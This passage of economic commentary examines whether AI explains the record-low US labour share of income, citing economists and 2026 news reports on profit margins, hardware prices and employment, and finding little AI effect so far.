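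Most of this fall happened before AI could do much work, although it resembles what the models predict. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the business measure has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Only the last few points of the decline could have much to do with recent AI. Economists also disagree about the longer trend, and Imas cites research that finds no decline when the accounting rules stay the same over time.

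Higher profit margins, like higher robot prices, can also lower workers' share of income even if machines replace no one. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and that shortages had let makers of memory and other AI hardware raise their prices.

Imas told Patel that studies of the whole labour market find almost no effect of AI on employment so far, apart from slower growth in jobs for junior programmers. This suggests that AI is not yet replacing workers on a large scale. There is little sign of self-replicating capital either. About half of the price of American computers and electronics goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier, and Trammell describes that share as very stable.
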